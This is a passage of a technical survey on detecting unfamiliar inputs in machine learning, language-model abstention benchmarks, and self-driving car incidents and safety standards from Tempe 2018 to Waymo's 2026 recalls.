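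How much this matters depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. A car can safely ease off the accelerator for a false alarm, but stopping on a motorway for one is dangerous. If the alarm goes to a person, they will learn to ignore it if its success rate is 2%, as F-16 pilots learned to ignore their early ground-collision warnings.

### When house numbers look more likely than dogs

A generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher probability than images like those it was trained on. Flagging improbable inputs can therefore miss unfamiliar ones, although it might seem a more principled approach because the model learns the distribution of its training images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported this problem in a model trained on CIFAR-10. It measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means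 a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image.

Three kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs rated images of house numbers as more likely than the photographs. Models trained on pictures of clothes also rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothes. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely. Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to the pixel values of the house numbers, which vary less than those of the photographs and sit near the middle of the range the photographs cover.

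A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence is so atypical that anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Jie Ren and colleagues proposed one remedy in 2019, which is to divide an image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model that captures mostly background. This separates familiar from unfamiliar images better, but engineers have to decide what counts as background.

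### What no detector can promise

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their 2022 proofs about when detection is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best error rate its family of classifiers can reach as the amount of familiar data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

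No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. One reason is that the two can overlap. Suppose a blurred image could be a dog, which is in the training data, or a wolf, which isn't. The best decision depends on how often wolves turn up, and a training set without wolves contains no information about that. Even without overlap, detection isn't always learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that, in that case, a standard class of neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

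They also found favourable cases, including images whose content and style differ clearly from the training set's. They advise designing detectors for particular settings rather than expecting a universal one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition so that the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, which makes several of the impossible cases possible. However, a team that can't tell which case it is in still won't know how much data it needs.

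### The wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more practical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Softmax and energy scores measure how unsure a network is about which of its labels to use, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those in training. None of these measures whether the image comes from a different distribution than the training data.

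In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the features that separate cats from dogs, so the network represented dogs much like cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Uncertainty can also make familiar images look unfamiliar. A network may be uncertain with good reason about a familiar photograph that contains two labelled objects, and uncertainty scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

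Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Larger networks trained on web data did better. But even a classifier that had seen both the familiar and the unfamiliar features could not fully separate them, and more than 5% error remained for the largest network.
- Training a network to be unsure about a sample of outliers improved detection of most new categories, but cost over 10% in accuracy on altered pictures of familiar ones.
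- An extra "none of these" category, trained on cups and skyscrapers, caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice.
- Methods that measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters got worse with more familiar data, because that uncertainty shrinks even if the data never include anything new.

The argument is convincing for new categories that resemble old ones. It is less damaging if engineers want to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, since they don't need an alarm for a snowy street that the network still classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. But if the network confidently labels a dog "cat", the detector misses both the unfamiliar input and the wrong answer.

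### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. To reach 90%, engineers might take 999 labelled images that the network hasn't trained on and score how badly each correct label fits the network's output. For a new image, they keep every label that scores no worse than the 900th smallest of those scores. An easy image may get only "pedestrian", while a hard one may get "pedestrian or cyclist".

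The guarantee holds for any network, but only on average and only if the new images come from the same source as the 999. If 5% of the images are taken at night, the sets might contain the right answer for 92% of day images and 52% of night images, which averages to 90%. For a taxi that does half its driving after dark, coverage falls to 72%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting the 999 images. Their method uses the same ratio as importance weighting and has the same difficulty if there are hardly any night images.

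In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method that needs no such ratio. It adjusts a setting that controls the size of the sets, making the next ones larger whenever a set misses the right answer and slightly smaller whenever a set contains it. If a miss changes the setting nine times as much as a hit, the long-run miss rate settles at 10% however the data change. But someone has to supply the right answers soon afterwards, and the misses may still cluster, for instance in the first minutes of a storm.

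### New rules and new objects

A changed rule may not be visible in any single input. If the rent on a Monopoly square doubles, each position on the board still looks normal, and a player can discover the change only by comparing what happened with what they expected.

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, tested agents on this sort of novelty. Some teams designed the changes, and others built agents without knowing what the changes would be. The test environments included Monopoly, a version of Angry Birds, a world based on Minecraft and a pole-balancing task. In each trial an agent played a run of ordinary games, and then the evaluators introduced a novelty that lasted until the end of the trial. A detection counted only if the agent raised an alarm after the change and none before it. This standard is demanding, because an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm per game has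 only about a 61% chance of getting through 50 ordinary games without one.

The evaluators also counted how many changed games an agent played before it raised an alarm, and compared its later results with those of agents that did not adapt. In some trials they told the agent when the change had happened, to distinguish failing to notice the change from failing to cope with it.

The published results come mostly from individual teams. In 2023, Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues described a pole-balancing agent with a hand-written model of the physics. When the pole moved differently from the model's prediction, the agent searched for a revision to the model, such as stronger gravity, to explain the difference. It recovered very quickly from the changes the team tested, and people could read the revised model to see what it had inferred. A mismatch can reveal almost any kind of novelty, but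 the agent could only revise quantities already in the model, so it couldn't explain a change that the model had no way to represent.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, ask whether new observations are still improving a system's understanding of how inputs relate to outputs. The most common older measure, Shannon surprise, is −log p(y|x), which is large when outcome y is improbable given input x. By that measure, every throw at a dartboard is surprising because the dart is unlikely to hit any exact spot, even though nobody learns anything from where it lands.

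Mutual information, I, is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information surprise is the change in its estimated value when m new observations join n old ones. If the true relationship is steady, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the change stays within

log(m + n) − log n ± √[2m log(2/ρ)] · log(m + n)/(m + n).

The range is about −0.24 to +0.43 with 100 old observations, 10 new ones and ρ at 0.1. A value below it suggests more noise, a changed process or a system that keeps sampling the same spot. A value above it suggests less noise, a real discovery or exploration so fast that nothing gets checked. The system chooses a response by working out which kind of uncertainty changed most. It may explore more or less, or it may split its records into old and new, continue with both and later drop the version that fits worse.

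Wang and colleagues tried this on a simulated pollution map with ten moving sensors, where a new source appeared every 50 steps. Adding their policy to four existing ways of choosing where to measure cut the average error by 24% to 76%. A conventional rule that discarded old data after a run of improbable readings did far worse than no rule, because it kept triggering and left too little data.

The measure needs at least two new observations before it can react, and it has been tested only in simulations. It suits a system that maps a slowly changing process, but it could not help a car respond to a single strange object in the road.

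### Scenes that are odd because of what they mean

A truck carrying traffic lights to a building site is made of familiar parts, and a detector may correctly report several red lights ahead, but those lights don't mean "stop". In 2023, Amine Elhafsi and colleagues proposed that a language model could catch such cases from a description of what the car's cameras had detected, because its training text contains so much about how the world normally works.

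Large models are slow, so in 2024 Rohan Sinha and colleagues split the job into two stages. A small language model first converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which the system compares with stored lists from ordinary operation. If none of them is close, a larger model works out whether the anomaly matters and which of several prepared fallbacks to use. While the larger model runs, the controller makes only movements that keep all those fallbacks possible. The quick comparison was better at spotting anomalies than asking GPT models of the time to reason about each scene. Because it only measures how far a description is from past ones, it could miss a dangerous scene whose description sounds familiar.

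Sinha was also among the researchers who applied the idea to boats. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, used 40 harbour scenes from a small research ferry to test models that accept both images and text. Ten scenes each showed a diver's warning flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. An image generator had added the fires and the signs. The program drew up to 15 short paths over open water on the camera image, and the model had to describe the hazard and then choose a path or stay in place.

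Another language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 1 against short human-written answers. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Choosing a path was harder. At least 11 people had marked the acceptable choices in each scene, and the best model's majority choice over three attempts matched one of these 68% of the time. Always steering to starboard scored 50%, and always staying put 45%. With only 40 scenes, the model's 95% interval is 52% to 80%, so its advantage over these simple rules is uncertain.

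The models did worst with the small, real hazards. Nearly 64% of the answers about diver flags fell in the lowest quarter of all scores, compared with 1% of those about the edited-in fires. The models often mistook the flag for a buoy. Some of these answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which sounds sensible to a supervisor but had nothing to do with the divers.

Five trials on the water tested the handover. A person raised the alert by hand, so the trials did not show whether the ferry could have detected the flag by itself. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, the ferry followed it at walking pace or slower, and an operator on shore then took over with a joystick. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels suggesting that a remote takeover needs more than 20 seconds even in simple cases. A faster model could move the vessel somewhere safer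 in that time, but in these trials an operator might have been ready before the model had chosen a path.

The operators wanted a constant, obvious sign of whether they or the ferry had control. They disliked dividing their attention between the map and the camera view, and asked for the hazard, its distance and the planned path to appear on the camera image. Under time pressure they preferred a few words to a paragraph. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard, which would have saved them from searching for it again.

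### Do language models know what they don't know?

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an alarm is declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience that November to measure how often models decline, using 6,000 difficult factual questions in 42 topics. Most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know", and the firm wanted a test that penalised guessing.

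Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

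The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined, not among all its answers. In an invented example, two models are each asked 100 questions. One gets 60 right and 24 wrong and declines 16, so its rate is 24/40, or 60%. The other gets 20 right and 3 wrong and declines 77, so its rate is 3/80, or about 4%. The first is more useful to someone who can check its answers, but the second is safer for someone who can't. The first also has the higher net score, the firm's measure of right answers minus wrong ones, by 36 to 17. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

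The rate can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the model before it, while accuracy rose only modestly. Such a large drop with little change in knowledge suggests that the rate depends heavily on how readily a model guesses, which developers can influence in training.

A model could get a low rate of wrong answers by declining almost every question, so a low rate doesn't show that it recognises the limits of its knowledge. To test that, researchers would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined and check whether its error rate was much higher on those than on the questions it had chosen to answer.

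## Self-driving cars and the rules for leaving known conditions, 2018 to 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on a route the company's cars had driven about 50,000 times. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Investigators found no sensor or computer failure in either car. The software ran as its engineers had designed it, so checking the cars for faulty parts would not have prevented either accident.

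### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 on a dry Sunday night, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo driven by Uber's software, with one safety driver at the wheel, was approaching at about 44 mph. The table is based on the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

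| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
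| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its category, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the category changed, it discarded the earlier positions. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so after most of these changes the software treated the woman as stationary, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

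The software's design also did not account for people who cross the road outside crosswalks, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard when it didn't need to. The safety driver was supposed to take over in emergencies, but the car made no sound to alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In that case, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

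Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Uber also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

Better prediction would have helped far more. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to allow for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a revised version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had disabled it because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

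The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause.

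It also blamed Uber's weak oversight and its lack of measures against complacency. The company had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn. It seldom checked the cameras that faced its drivers, yet it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in under a year. This driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 against relying on a person to watch for something that almost never happens.

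### San Francisco, October 2023

In January 2024, Cruise released an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

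Cruise had programmed its cars to respond differently to different types of collision. This car should have made an emergency stop, but its software classified the impact as a side collision, which called for pulling over in the outermost lane. The software located an impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. At that point the bodywork hid the woman from the relevant lidar sensors, except for one raised leg that stuck out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a labelling error in its map prevented the software from treating the spot as a place to stop.

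A side camera showed her legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel's rotation had diverged from the others' by more than a preset limit. Without that limit, it might have driven on for up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the car's behaviour before the impact. The car had accelerated while she was crossing its own lane. Almost five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software considered only collisions involving the car itself.

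Koopman also argues that the car could have avoided her altogether by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent put the last possible moment for braking at 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed, so this would have worked only if the car had braked without any delay. Braking when the Nissan struck her would have given the car two more seconds.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging, and Cruise recalled 950 cars.

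Neither investigation used Endsley's levels, but the stages of driving software roughly correspond to them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) matches detecting and tracking objects to Level 1, working out what a scene means to Level 2, and predicting what other road users will do to Level 3. On one interpretation, Uber's car detected the woman early (Level 1) but did not work out what she was (Level 2), so it could not predict her path (Level 3). Its safety driver failed at Level 1. Cruise's car failed at Level 3 before the impact and at Levels 1 and 2 after it. Other interpretations are possible, since losing track of a person could count as a failure at Level 1 or Level 2.

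### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. In Tempe, Uber's covered mapped urban and rural roads, day and night, at speeds up to 45 mph and in any weather except heavy rain and snow. After the crash, Uber narrowed the domain to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

A car can detect that it is leaving its domain only if engineers turn each condition into something it can measure. Location is the easiest condition to measure. Uber's car matched its sensor readings against a detailed map, and drivers could engage the software only on mapped routes. Near the end of a route, the car sounded an alert. If the driver did not take over, it sounded another and gradually slowed down.

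Uber relied on its safety drivers to judge the weather. A driverless car needs a measurable substitute for "heavy rain", such as a minimum lidar range, set with a margin above the car's stopping distance. If the car needs 60 metres to stop, a warning when the range has fallen to 50 metres comes too late.

The Tempe crash happened within all of Uber's listed limits. The list did not include the assumption that failed, which was that people cross at crosswalks, so a monitor that checked only the listed conditions would have reported normal operation until the impact.

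### When stopping is not safe

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance or get hit from behind, and a railway crossing is one of the worst places to stop.

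To move somewhere better, the car must perceive its surroundings and plan a path, but those functions may have just failed. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had the same problem with landing.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because of public anger about stranded robotaxis blocking streets. He would have the car wait for remote assistance after a collision and stay still until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. Waiting would block a lane for a little longer, which is a minor problem after a real collision, but the delays would add up if the collision detector often gave false alarms.

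One amendment to new United Nations rules, listed by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with a more modest term, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. These hazards can come from a gap in the specification (such as leaving out jaywalkers), a performance limit (such as lidar that cannot detect objects under the bumper), or foreseeable misuse.

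The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers first look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, then change the design or narrow the operational design domain, and test the car in the scenarios they know. They use varied simulations and long drives to find hazardous scenarios they don't know about. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, and a successful fix makes it safe. Engineers must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before release, and they keep looking for new hazards afterwards.

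Good-Turing estimation, a statistical rule, roughly estimates the chance that a fleet's next surprise will be of a kind it has not met before. If the fleet has logged 1,000 surprises and 50 of them are the only examples of their kind, that chance is about 50/1,000, or 5%. The estimate applies only where the fleet has been driving, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kind will be.

### Why miles alone are not enough

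A company could try to skip this analysis and simply drive until the record speaks for itself. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far it would have to drive. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, this chance must be at most 5% at the human rate, so

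n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a death to meet the requirement, or about 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Commercial fleets have made the first figure easier to reach. If 3,000 robotaxis each cover 200 miles a day, they reach 275 million miles in about 15 months. The formula assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but companies update their software and expand into new cities. Mileage is better evidence about common harms, such as injuries. At the human rate of about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

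Cruise's accident was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. By the same formula, five million miles without such an injury could not rule out a true rate of one every 1.7 million miles. The total mileage also cannot show how the car will behave after an unusual collision if no such collision has happened yet.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

Koopman led the drafting of the safety standard UL 4600, first published in 2020. It requires a company to write a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The main claim might be that the car is safe in its operational design domain, and one supporting claim that it detects pedestrians anywhere on the road in time to stop. Track tests, simulations and driving logs could supply the evidence. The standard has long lists of matters to consider but sets no pass mark.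 An independent assessor looks for gaps in the argument.

Once the car is in use, the company tests its claims against field data. Suppose it claims that the software loses track of a nearby pedestrian in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, but the logs show a rate of three in 10,000. The claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the company must correct the car or the argument. Counting how often the software changed an object's category might have exposed the flaw before the Tempe crash.

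The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and chooses much of the evidence. In early 2023 Cruise's owner, General Motors, told investors that a safety management system would support the robotaxi expansion. Some Cruise staff later described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". An assessor has to challenge that sort of judgement before an accident happens.

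### What the rules demand in late 2026

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, combines much of this in guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. Like ISO 21448 and UL 4600, it is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel Global Technical Regulation covers countries under a different treaty. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that their simulations are credible, according to UN News (2026). They must also combine virtual, track and road tests, write a safety case, and monitor their cars after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*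 (2026). The benchmark in the January draft was a "competent and careful human driver".

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the text took two years of intensive drafting.

The UN Regulation takes effect only in countries that belong to its treaty and have neither objected nor opted out (United Nations, 2026). The United States does not belong to that treaty. It has joined the treaty behind the Global Technical Regulation, but would have to write its own rule to put that regulation into effect.

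The United States still has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make companies submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads (restated in NHTSA's 2020 reply). In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It has also proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in driverless cars.

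Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants objective standards so that a company can know for certain whether its vehicle complies. The UN rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Fixed tests are easier to enforce and harder to dispute, but engineers can prepare for a published test, much as pilots can prepare for a stall they know is coming. A safety case can cover more if the assessor is competent and willing to refuse approval.

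### Can a list cover what nobody foresaw?

The main criticism of this framework is that people write an operational design domain in advance, so it cannot list conditions nobody foresaw. No one at Cruise had written a condition excluding pedestrians thrown into the car's path by another vehicle, and a car could not have checked such a condition anyway.

Defenders can reply that the domain only has to limit a car's exposure, while other measures deal with surprises inside it. A monitor can respond to a symptom without identifying the cause, as when the wheel limit stopped Cruise's car although the software never detected that a person was trapped. Many omissions were also foreseeable. Jaywalkers and emergency scenes are common, yet in July 2026 the government was still urging companies to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says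 AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

Engineers should find some of the rest through feedback from the field, but how much this helps depends on how the surprises are distributed. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles. If there are ten kinds, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, fixing five of them halves the risk. If there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles, fixing a hundred reduces it by only 1%. Koopman has long warned that the second case may be more realistic. Engineers would then need cars that respond safely to whole classes of surprise, because fixing each kind separately would take too long.

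Field data also arrive too late if one unforeseen condition affects every car in a city at once. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

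## Robotaxis at scale meet blackouts, floods and school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless cars in late November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A year earlier, its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* of their behaviour around school buses. At that rate, a problem that occurs once in a million miles occurs about twice a week. One storm or power cut can also give hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

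### A blackout and a queue

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals on major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent a person a request to confirm its choice before it moved. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the existing congestion.

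The people who answer provide remote assistance, which means they give a car information or advice from a distance while its software keeps driving. A small staff can serve a large fleet because most cars need no help at any given moment, but this works only if the cars need help at different times.

In an illustration with invented numbers, 600 cars each send one question every 50 minutes on average, or 12 a minute in total. Ten assistants, each taking 30 seconds per answer, can handle 20 a minute. If the cars send their questions independently, more than 20 arrive in only about 1% of minutes, and the queue soon clears.

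Then the power fails, and each moving car sends a question every 20 minutes instead. Questions now arrive at 30 a minute, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute at first. Growth slows because waiting cars send no new questions, and the queue levels off at about 200 cars, a third of the fleet. The other 400 send 20 questions a minute, the most the assistants can answer, and each car waits about ten minutes for a reply. If confusion on the streets also doubles the time an answer takes, the queue levels off at 400 cars and the wait rises to 40 minutes.

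Twice as many assistants could handle the original 30 questions a minute, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. The company could also cut the number of questions. If each car sent one every 40 minutes during the blackout, the original ten people could keep up. Waymo chose the second approach. It said it was sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution when the fleet was smaller. The drawback is that a person checks fewer of the car's decisions.

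A real queue can be worse than this one because stopped cars get in one another's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith suspected that poor sorting and assignment of requests had made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo's account supports the shortage but not necessarily the poor sorting, since it omits the number of requests and the length of the waits.

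Smith also asked what would have happened if the outage had taken down the mobile networks. Waymo's rival Cruise had a milder version of that problem in August 2023, when about ten of its cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district on the night of a large music festival. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network. More assistants would not have helped, because the messages were not getting through.

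Smith thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for an answer has not reached an adequate minimal risk condition. He wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that condition. During the blackout, Waymo eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Giving the cars more information about power cuts could not prevent every jam. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. At least two others drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire.

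### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to get through, slowed down and carried on. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) names the city.

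The car had already noticed the hazard but responded wrongly, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have added little. Slowing down suits many uncertain hazards because it gives the software time to collect better evidence, but the car also needs to stop at some point if the evidence doesn't improve. Waymo left the cause blank in the filing. One plausible reason for designing the car to slow rather than stop is that most standing water is harmless, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a fast road would risk being hit from behind.

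Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain of 3,791 vehicles. The company used weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It applied these limits on the day of the incident, long before it could have written and tested new driving software. The limits don't improve the car's ability to recognize or handle water, so they protect it only when somebody has predicted the flood.

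Waymo told NHTSA that it was developing a final remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing that remedy. It is still unclear what the remedy was, or whether Waymo had installed it when a storm flooded San Francisco on 18 November.

On the morning of November 18, 2026, several Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco held up traffic because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo suspended its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Machine Record, an incident registry, puts the suspension at about 11 a.m. and lists one car that blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another that was out of action across the city (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Waymo said it had tracked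 the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

The flood recall concerned "higher speed roadways", and Oak and Cole is an ordinary city junction, so what happened there does not necessarily mean the recall failed. The cars may have been following a limit that Waymo drew too narrowly after San Antonio. They may also have been right to refuse to enter deep water, and still caused a jam. The suspension applied the interim remedy on a larger scale, this time after cars were stuck.

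Five days later Waymo paused its Bay Area service ahead of more storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing is a reasonable fallback while people have other ways to travel. Smith argues that emergency plans should also consider a city that has come to depend on automated vehicles, where suspending the service could leave people without transport when they need to get out.

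### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. In Atlanta, one drove around the front of a bus and down its other side while students were getting off.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. The rule had not caused the fault until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the road.

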